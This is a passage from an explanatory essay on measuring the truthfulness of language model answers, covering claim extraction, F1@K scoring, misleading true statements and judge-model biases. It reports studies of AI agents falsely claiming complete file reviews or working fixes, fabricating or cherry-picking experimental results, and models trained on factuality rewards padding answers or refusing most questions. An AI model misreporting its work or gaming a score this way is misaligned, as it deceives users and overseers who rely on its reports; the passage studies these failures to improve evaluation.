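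Expressivists think the sentence expresses an attitude rather than describing anything. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that moral judgements express the speaker's feelings, so calling something wrong is a bit like booing it. On a similar view, the telescope claim expresses approval of Webb and is neither true nor false. Peter Geach raised the best-known objection. Someone can accept the sentence "If Webb is the best investment NASA has made, NASA should build another" without approving of Webb, so the words "Webb is the best investment NASA has made" can't be expressing approval there. Yet they seem to mean the same as when they stand alone, because anyone who accepts both the conditional and the original claim can validly conclude that NASA should build another.

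Later expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn, have tried to explain how people can reason with value judgements and call them true even if these judgements begin as expressions of attitude. Their explanation works best with a deflationary account of truth, on which calling a judgement true just repeats it. The judgement then has only a disquotational truth condition ("cruelty is wrong" is true if and only if cruelty is wrong), with no substantive condition for an evaluator to check.

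The evaluator has to decide how to treat the claim before philosophers settle this. If the answer includes a standard, as in "NASA's best investment in terms of scientific papers per dollar", she can check the claim against that standard whichever account is right. Otherwise, it is safest to report the claim separately and leave it out of the truth score. Realists will object that this ignores some truths, but evaluators have no agreed way to identify them. A judge model should not mark the claim true just because the model tends to produce the same opinion or because the claim was common in its training data.

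### What a model did

The claim "I checked NASA's website for this" is true if the model requested a page from NASA's site, received its contents and compared them with the answer before replying. A reader can check most of this in the log of the model's tool calls. Such claims matter more now that models work for hours as agents, running programs and editing files, because a busy user may read only the final report.

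Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for every model to read at once, and nobody told the agents to cheat. The researchers then checked the logs and applied a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results.

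In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't touch every file. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file, so a user who trusted the report could have approved a faulty program.

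The models misled users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 made explicit false claims in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and never simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 54. Checking individual claims would make Grok look far more truthful, because an omission isn't a false claim. But a report can mislead even when every claim in it is true.

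Yang and colleagues studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a typical case from another part of their study, a database was missing tables. The agent added code and said it "ensures tables exist", but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out when the same errors came back. Among claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated success in this way, and dealing with such a case took the user 4.3 further turns on average.

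Some of the claims in the 37% may have been true. As Yang and colleagues point out, a gap in the evidence doesn't show that a claim is false. An agent that says "this fixes the bug" without testing may be right by luck. The researchers distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records, and scores for truthfulness should reflect that distinction. They left a claim unresolved when the records couldn't establish the state of the work.

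Research agents have similar problems. *MLR-Bench* (2025) found fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases it inspected, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026). The latter paper also describes agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection. The reported number could be accurate in such a case, but the way the agent got it is misleading.

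Logs settle these claims only if the logs are complete and the evaluator matches them to the right claim. "The tests passed" may be true of yesterday's version of a program but false of today's. A log can also show that NASA's page loaded without showing that the model used it.

### What state a model is in

Models also make claims about their inner states, such as "I'm fairly sure about this" or "I find this telescope fascinating." No log records a feeling, and researchers don't agree on what would make such a claim true. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria for a good report. The report has to be accurate, and the state has to cause it. That causation has to happen inside the model, rather than through the model reading its own earlier words and guessing. Finally, the report has to come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation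 of the state into language.

The first criterion is already hard to test, because nobody has an independent record of the state. Some researchers therefore create the state themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a pattern of internal activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and similar things. Ferrara added this pattern to Llama and Qwen models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The pattern also altered what the models wrote, so a model might have inferred the answer from its own text. To control for this, Ferrara asked the same question with the altered text in view but the pattern switched off.

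The models almost never reported the pattern. In 52,920 reports, the smaller models hardly ever named an added emotion unless the text alone already revealed it, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe reading the models' activations distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The pattern also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain pattern and at most 29% with a sadness pattern.

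So when these models answered that nothing had changed, they were wrong about their own computation. The experiment can't show whether they felt anything. It tested fairly small models from 2024. Ferrara mentions earlier work in which commercial models sometimes detected and named concepts that researchers had injected.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that evidence from other methods is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the second did not get from the records. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

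Asking a model to rate its emotions numerically doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that when researchers altered a model's emotional state, its self-ratings moved in the expected direction, so the ratings depended on something internal. But a rating was often more closely related to a probe for a different emotion than to a probe for the emotion being rated, and asking for a rating disturbed the emotional state. An evaluator who took the ratings at face value could therefore record the wrong emotion.

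*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which checks whether the same internal mechanism produces both a model's choices and its description of them. The paper reports trying this on 32 pairs of specially trained models. The method suits claims about preferences because evaluators can compare the description with the model's choices. A claim like "I find this telescope fascinating" comes with no such choices, so an evaluator should record it as unjudged until researchers agree on how to check it.

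## Splitting an open-ended answer into checkable claims

An evaluator who knows what would make each kind of claim true still has to find the claims in an answer. Most sentences in the telescope answer contain only one claim, but sentences in real answers contain more. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies that ChatGPT wrote. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others. Giving each sentence a single verdict would treat one with a single wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout.

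### From sentences to claims

The usual procedure has four steps, and a program normally carries them out by prompting a language model.

1. Split the text into short statements. "It launched in 2021 and orbits L2" becomes "It launched in 2021" and "It orbits L2".
2. Restore the context that each statement lost. "It launched in 2021" becomes "The James Webb Space Telescope launched in 2021".
3. Drop whatever nobody can verify, such as opinions, advice and fiction.
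4. Pass the remaining claims on for checking, for example against search results.

Skipping the second step leaves claims that can't be checked with a search engine. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, the FActScore program extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", without naming him. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reduced this problem by giving the model each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if the text answers one. Restoring context can also introduce errors. If a paragraph about Webb mentions Hubble, the program may replace "it" with the wrong telescope's name and produce a false claim that the answer never made.

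For the third step, Song and colleagues count a claim as verifiable if it describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. By this standard, GPT-4 made 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence when it continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 per sentence when it wrote stories.

This step can remove claims that matter. Of the six telescope claims, the program would probably keep the launch date, the distance and "the largest telescope in space". All three are true on their usual readings, so the answer would score 100%. The program would probably drop "I checked NASA's website for this", which could be a lie.

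Extraction therefore needs its own tests. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three: the answer must imply every extracted claim, the claims must cover everything verifiable in the answer, and no claim may lack context that would change its verdict. In the first test, 99% of the claims from the paper's extractor, Claimify, passed. Claimify also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous in context, as can happen with "the largest telescope in space". *VeriFact* (2025) instead compares extractors' output with lists of facts that people have corrected. Four annotators reviewed 1,168 extracted facts, adding missing context and any facts that had been left out.

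Some programs extract and verify claims in a single step. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model trained to do this for all the claims in a text at once. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for whole models, so it is better at ranking models than at judging one answer.

### One sentence, several scores

Suppose a model writes "Webb, an infrared telescope, launched from French Guiana on 24 December 2021." Only the day is wrong.

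| How the evaluator splits the sentence | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | The whole sentence (false) | 0% |
| Into two statements | Webb is an infrared telescope; it launched from French Guiana on 24 December 2021 (false) | 50% |
| Into separate details | Webb is an infrared telescope; it launched from French Guiana; it launched on 24 December 2021 (false) | 67% |
| As finely as possible | The three claims above, plus: it launched; it launched in 2021; it launched in December 2021 | 83% |

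The two middle rows are both reasonable, and no fact about Webb makes one better than the other. The last row is harder to defend, because the statement that Webb launched on 24 December 2021 already includes the three added claims. But real programs split text this way. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, a checker from 2024, turned one description into "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two further claims about how good a museum it is.

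Checkers differ widely in how many claims they check. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several checkers on the same 380 answers. SAFE checked an average of 94 claims per answer, and VeriScore checked 34. Even one checker can vary between runs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, and the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. An 80% score from one checker is therefore hard to compare with an 80% score from another.

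Wang and colleagues' own checker avoids much of this by keeping most sentences whole. It lists the people, places and things a sentence mentions and links each pair that the sentence directly connects. If everything is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, it judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, rewrites any unresolved links as new claims and searches again. It counts a sentence as refuted if it finds any part false.

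To test this, they used FastFact-Bench, a 2025 dataset of 6,953 claims that people had extracted from those 380 answers, and traced the claims back to 5,020 sentences. They compared three checkers on the 2,468 sentences that all three had covered, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough evidence), ElementCheck's accuracy, averaged over the verdicts, was 57%, compared with 52% for VeriScore, 48% for a checker called FastFact and 33% for chance. When the only question was whether the evidence supported the sentence, ElementCheck and VeriScore tied at about 74%.

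ElementCheck judged only 17.5 sentences per answer, about half as many items as VeriScore, so fine splitting seems to improve accuracy less than one might expect. Using the links to choose which sentences to split may not help much either, since choosing them by length or at random worked nearly as well. However, when a whole sentence is refuted, the verdict doesn't show how much of it was wrong.

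### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

FActScore made claim-by-claim checking popular. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into facts by correcting a first draft from a language model. Other annotators then compared each fact with Wikipedia. For an answer y with a list of facts A and a knowledge source C, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

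$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Claims were also less reliable near the end of a biography than near the beginning, a pattern that a test with one-line answers would miss.

Min and colleagues stated three assumptions: nobody disputes whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies as the topic and Wikipedia as the source because these roughly satisfy the assumptions. An answer about the minimum wage would violate at least the first assumption.

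In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE, a checker that searches Google. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE splits text with FActScore's instructions, then rewrites vague references and discards irrelevant claims. They found that it also discarded claims worth checking. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to produce lists of claims with little unverifiable content. Their human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, but the raters were looking for lists of that kind.

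### Precision, recall and F1@K

FActScore measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. A model can therefore get a perfect score by stating one safe fact and stopping. SAFE's scoring method adds recall, which measures how much the answer says. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

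K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, and F1@K is 0 if S is 0. The table shows an answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, followed by two ways of changing it, all with K = 64.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Five safe facts and nothing else | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
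| Original plus 24 easy facts | 64 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

F1@K penalises the very short answer but rewards padding. The third answer gets the highest combined score for precision and recall, even if its 24 additions are as trivial as "Telescopes collect light".

The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Evaluators usually set it to the median number of claims per answer across the models they are testing, so a model's score depends on how many claims the others made. Amatya and colleagues scored one model's biographies with different values of K, and its F1@K fell from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, whereas VeriScore originally used the median number of all extracted claims. The median for supported claims can't be higher than the median for all claims, so using it gives the same answer equal or higher recall.

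Padding can also inflate a score that measures only precision. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would score 100%. They showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could exceed 80% without giving any substantial information.

Their remedy is to filter the claims before checking them. The filter keeps no two claims where one implies the other, and it favours claims that would be surprising to someone who knew only trivial things about the subject:

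$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

H stands for statements true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". A claim with a probability of 0.99 given H gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 4.6. In the finest split of the telescope sentence, the filter should keep "Webb launched on 24 December 2021" and drop the three vaguer claims about the launch, which brings the score back to 67%. But a surprising fact can be irrelevant, so Jiang and colleagues add a yes-or-no check on whether the sentence it came from addresses the prompt.

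### When the score becomes a training target

These weaknesses matter more once developers train models to score well. *FactAlign* (2024), for example, labels a model's own answers with a checker based on FActScore and SAFE, then trains the model on the labels. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods, including FactAlign. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five.

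They also trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each method and tested all five versions on biographies, other requests for facts and two sets of short questions. No method improved substantially on the original model. Two gains were statistically significant. One was a gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after the researchers had filtered out irrelevant claims. The other came from the model trained with FAITH, which had learned to answer in very few words.

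FAITH's training examples had short answers, and after training on them the model's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. The trained model had the highest precision of all the versions, at 0.37 compared with 0.35 for the original model, but its F1@K was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the original. Another method, KnowRL, had a similar problem on short questions. Its published model scored 5.7% on 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 2.0% before training, as its developers had reported. But the score counted only the questions the model answered. After training, the refusal rate had risen from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

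A third method, FactGRPO, can reward padding. The main part of its reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 earns 0.45, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.71. When the researchers asked one version for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. That answer earned 0.93 on this part of the reward.

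It is less clear that the reward taught the model to pad its answers. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across the methods that wrote long answers. Excluding these claims from the count lowered those methods' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other requests. The true drops are probably smaller, because when two human annotators checked the "irrelevant" labels, they confirmed only 55% of those on which they agreed with each other.

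The study used much less training than some of the original papers, with about a tenth of FactGRPO's training steps, and trained each method only once, so it doesn't show that the methods fail at full scale. Its evidence about measurement is stronger. Changing the judge, the source of evidence or K affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

### Recall that depends on content

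Recall up to K counts supported claims without asking which facts the answer should have included. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the count with a list of reference facts. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and asks a judge model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). Each fact's importance is:

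$$\text{imp} = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

The weights α and β are normally both 1. Recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all reference facts.

Suppose the list for a question about Webb has three facts: its launch date (rated 5 and 5, so its importance is 2), its mirror's width (4 and 4, so 1.5) and a subcontractor's name (2 and 1, so 0.25). An answer with the launch date and mirror width has a weighted recall of 0.93, while one with the launch date and subcontractor has 0.60. Without weights, both would get 0.67.

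Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly old models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and concluded that models do better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for two of the three sets of prompts. On one set, precision was 20% to 33% and recall only 4% to 9%. But on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Both measures also depend on retrieval, because a true claim counts as unsupported if the retrieved documents don't mention it, and a missing fact doesn't lower recall if none of them contains it. When Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance, the models covered the top few more reliably than the full list.

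### True claims that mislead

A reference list can detect some misleading omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision. It reports that her father's annulment put her status in doubt and that she lost her place in the line of succession, but leaves out how she regained it and became queen. Any good history of the period explains how she did, so a reference list would include it.

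Other omissions are harder to detect. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an example that the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published in 1981. John has recently started going out with Mary, and he asks her whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before.

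A program would extract one claim from Mary's answer, about Valentino's illness, and find it true. No reference list about Valentino's health would mention the date. John is misled because he assumes that Mary is answering his question, and her reply answers it only if Valentino was too ill to see anyone. His false belief comes from the question, the answer and his reasonable assumption together, but the program checks only the answer.

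The order of true statements can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MontageLie to test this. In its example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers made such texts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a controlled amount. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after the previous ones. In the easiest texts, 80% to 90% of the pairs of events were in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% in the hardest.

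A checker then had to give the original summary a higher score than the rearranged one. FActScore's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, because every event it checked had really happened. GPT-4o mini reached 0.64 when it judged each text as a whole. A stronger model would probably do better at judging whole texts, but it wouldn't help a method that checks each event separately, because the error is in how the events are arranged.

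Zheng and colleagues' own checker, DoveScore, adds a condition on the whole text. It separates events from descriptions, checks both, and then compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\,S_E\,S_O + (1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, α is the share of facts that are events, and S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a text has four events and one description, all supported, but two of the six pairs of events are reversed, FActScore would give it 100% and DoveScore 73%. On MontageLie, DoveScore reached 0.65, far above FActScore but barely above GPT-4o mini's judgment of the whole text. On the hardest texts, the best whole-text judge scored slightly higher than DoveScore.

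Checking the order of events doesn't catch a false implied cause when the order is right. "The company dismissed its safety officer in May. In June its factory burned down" suggests that the dismissal led to the fire, even if lightning caused it. A stated cause is easier to handle. If an answer says that the factory burned down because the company dismissed the officer, the program should keep that as a separate claim rather than split it into the same two true statements and lose the "because".

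### Misleading answers, truthfulness and honesty

Mary has clearly been dishonest with John, even though her answer meets both definitions in the first section. She is truthful because she states nothing false, and honest in the narrow sense because she believes what she says.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that the narrow definition of honesty is wrong. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this amounts to following the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, which includes being as informative as the conversation requires. They add a requirement they call Consideration: a speaker should ask whether the listener would still rely on the statement, given the stakes and the strength of the speaker's evidence. A model that identifies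 a mushroom as edible from one blurred photograph may believe its answer, but a user who knew how weak the evidence was wouldn't eat the mushroom.

This account treats misleading truths as a failure of honesty, not of truthfulness. In MontageLie, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues describe their rearranged texts as free of falsehoods but still label them as failing to match the source, so a model that wrote them would lose points for factual accuracy.

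One way to decide between these views is Grice's test of whether the speaker can take back the suggestion without contradicting herself. Mary could have added "but I saw him last night anyway", so her answer suggests, but doesn't assert, that she hasn't seen Valentino. If a text says that Amy went out with John and that Mike then became violent, adding that the violence came first would contradict it. The wrong order is therefore part of what the text asserts, and a better extractor would list it as a false claim. By this test, many of the MontageLie texts are plainly untruthful, while Mary's answer is misleading but true.

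Answers like Mary's may not count as dishonest when a chatbot gives them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that honesty applies only to systems it is appropriate to treat as persons. If a chatbot isn't such a system, its misleading but true answers are neither untruthful nor dishonest, although they deceive users just as effectively. A model can also mislead by accident, because it never learned the fact it left out. These are good reasons to score misleading answers separately, by what a reader would come to believe.

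Such a score has to be defined for a particular reader, because the same sentence can mislead one person and not another. In one of Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' examples, Moritz tells Kin and Bella to meet him at 16.15 when he means 16.30, because Bella is always fifteen minutes late. Kin knows this, so he learns the real time, while Bella is deceived. An evaluator could therefore choose a typical user, write down what that user would conclude from the answer, and check each conclusion as if the model had stated it. For John, the evaluator would check "Mary has not seen Valentino this week".

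## Deciding whether a claim meets its condition

After listing an answer's claims and writing a truth condition for each, an evaluator must decide whether each claim meets its condition. There are five common ways to do this, and each misses different errors.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference answer | The question, the model's answer and a stored correct answer | Match or no match | Mistakes in the stored answer |
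| Checking retrieved evidence | The claim and some passages | Supported, refuted or not enough evidence | Falsehoods that the passages repeat |
| Running a tool | A formal statement, a program or a calculation | Pass or fail | Mistakes in turning the claim into something the tool can run |
| Asking experts | The claim, and often reference material | Verdicts, which may conflict | Mistakes the experts share |
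| Asking a judge model alone | The claim and a prompt | A verdict, usually with a reason | Falsehoods the judge believes |

Evaluators often combine these methods. A judge model may make the comparison in the first two rows, and experts may write the reference answers. Tools are very reliable where they apply, but no program can determine whether Webb is the largest telescope in space. Using a judge model alone takes the least work, because it requires only a prompt.

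### A judge with nothing to consult

An evaluator might give a judge model the claim "Webb launched on 24 December 2021" and ask only "Is this true?" The prompt contains no evidence and no other condition, so the judge has to apply the disquotational condition using only what it learned in training. It will answer no if it learned that Webb launched on the 25th, and yes if it learned the 24th. The resulting score is the share of claims on which the judge agrees with the model being tested.

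This agreement can still be good evidence. If Webb had launched on a different day, the news reports would have given a different date, and the judge would probably have learned that one instead. So its belief about a well-documented event depends on what happened. But the evaluator has to know how often the judge is right about claims like the ones she is testing, and she can't learn this from the judge's verdicts.

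The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and the judge is right about 90 of the 100.

| Where the judge's ten mistakes fall | Claims the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| All on true claims | 70 |
| Eight on true claims, two on false ones | 74 |
| All on false claims | 90 |

The correct score is 80 in every row. The last row is the most likely if the judge and the tested model learned the same falsehoods from the same sources.

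People also grade claims by their own beliefs, and an expert who answers from memory has the same weakness as a judge model. But experts can usually look things up, which a judge model with only a claim in its prompt can't do.

### Judges with and without a reference answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge depends on its own knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and people graded the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then graded the same answers in three ways: with no reference, with a reference the judge had written, and with one written by a person.

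The researchers measured agreement with the human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave its usual mix of verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when it had to choose the correct one of two answers.

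| | No reference | GPT-4o's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

We would expect this if a judge without a reference mostly compares answers with its own beliefs. Writing its own reference first made GPT-4o's grading worse on the questions it had got wrong, because it was then grading against a wrong answer. Another judge, Phi-4, did no better than chance (−0.08) on the questions it had got wrong, but reached 0.75 with human references.

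A reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 when the references were GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. It fell to 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Evaluators can therefore let a model write the references, as long as a person checks them.

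These judges date from 2024 or earlier. A current model could answer more of the questions, so it would probably grade more of them well. But testing the newest models requires hard questions, which a judge is least likely to be able to answer.

References also change which mistakes a judge makes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that when two strong judges, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini, had no references, more than 80% of their errors were cases of accepting a wrong answer. With a reference, even a small Qwen3 model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, found that a judge that compared answers with official ones mostly made the opposite mistake. It rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted and accepted about 3% of those that people had rejected.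 Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required.

A reference answer can make a judge's assessments worse when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well judges found errors in news summaries. When judges were shown the original article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of this gain. Two accurate summaries can include different facts, and the judges may have treated some of these differences as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

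Judges don't always follow the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and measured whether 13 judges still graded by the reference provided. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. Judges often rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was something the judge already believed, so the judges understood the task but put their own beliefs first.

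More detailed instructions didn't solve this, but GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions, so the problem is probably smaller in current judges. It could still affect grading on facts that changed after a judge's training, since a correct, updated reference would look wrong to the judge. But a judge is sometimes right to ignore the reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference and still grade the answer correctly.

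### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that grades by its own beliefs should be generous to answers it would have given itself. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found this in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model had written which. For an answer by model j, let r_kj be the rank that judge k gave it, with 1 the best. The bias is the average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank from the answer's own model:

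$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

Both terms concern the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the judges as a whole also ranked it first, and its bias was only 0.97 places. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places and ranging from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

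Hiding the models' names didn't prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it by only 0.09 places. The bias was about as large, at 1.27 places, when the researchers compared judges from the same developer with judges from other developers.

These judges ranked overall clinical quality, which includes more than truth. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The measure also compares judges only with each other, and Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by physicians, so it is unclear whether a model or its outside judges ranked its answers more accurately.

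Judges also favor other models that behave like them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave other models and how similar those models were to the judge. Some of this correlation remained after controlling for accuracy.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question whether a judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a right one is showing favouritism. The judge may be unable to tell which answer is right. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how often the judge chose it over the right one. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

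In one set of open-ended tasks, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it favoured another model's inferior answer. Across 16 mostly older models and nine datasets, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

This convincingly corrects the claim that judges favour themselves, but it doesn't help a truthfulness test much, because a wrong answer passes whether the judge prefers its own work or can't answer the question. The second explanation also fits what Krumdick and colleagues found.

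### When a stronger judge helps

Defenders of judge models can reply that a judge can have more information than the model it grades, either because it is a stronger model or because it can read NASA's page with a search tool. They are often right. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references written by frontier models improved the verdicts of 11 open-source judges, whichever frontier model had written them. The judges were still relying on a model's beliefs, but that model was probably right more often than they were.

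Using a language model as the judge works when the judge knows something the tested model doesn't, as when a developer uses its best model to grade a small one. It works less well when the tested model is the best available. No judge can settle "It will still be working in 2040" today, and a judge can settle "I checked NASA's website" only if it can read the log. Using a judge from another developer also helps less than one might hope, because different judges often make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a second judge repeated 56% of one judge's errors on medical answers, against 28% expected by chance.

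Giving a judge the relevant evidence can help more than paying for a better judge. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it accepts. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

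In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply judged it three times and found no error. When the judge also saw the passages, it identified one that gave a price range per square foot.

No judge could have found that error from the reply alone, which partly explains why the overall difference is so large. The labels in these tests record whether a claim fits its source. The experiment therefore shows that even a capable judge can't make up for missing evidence, but it doesn't show how often a judge with the source correctly decides whether a claim is true.

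Verdicts from a judge that lacks the necessary information can also make a system worse. In another of their experiments, a system revised its text after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions the text was meant to follow. The share of requirements the text met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%.

### Asking whether a claim can be verified and refuted

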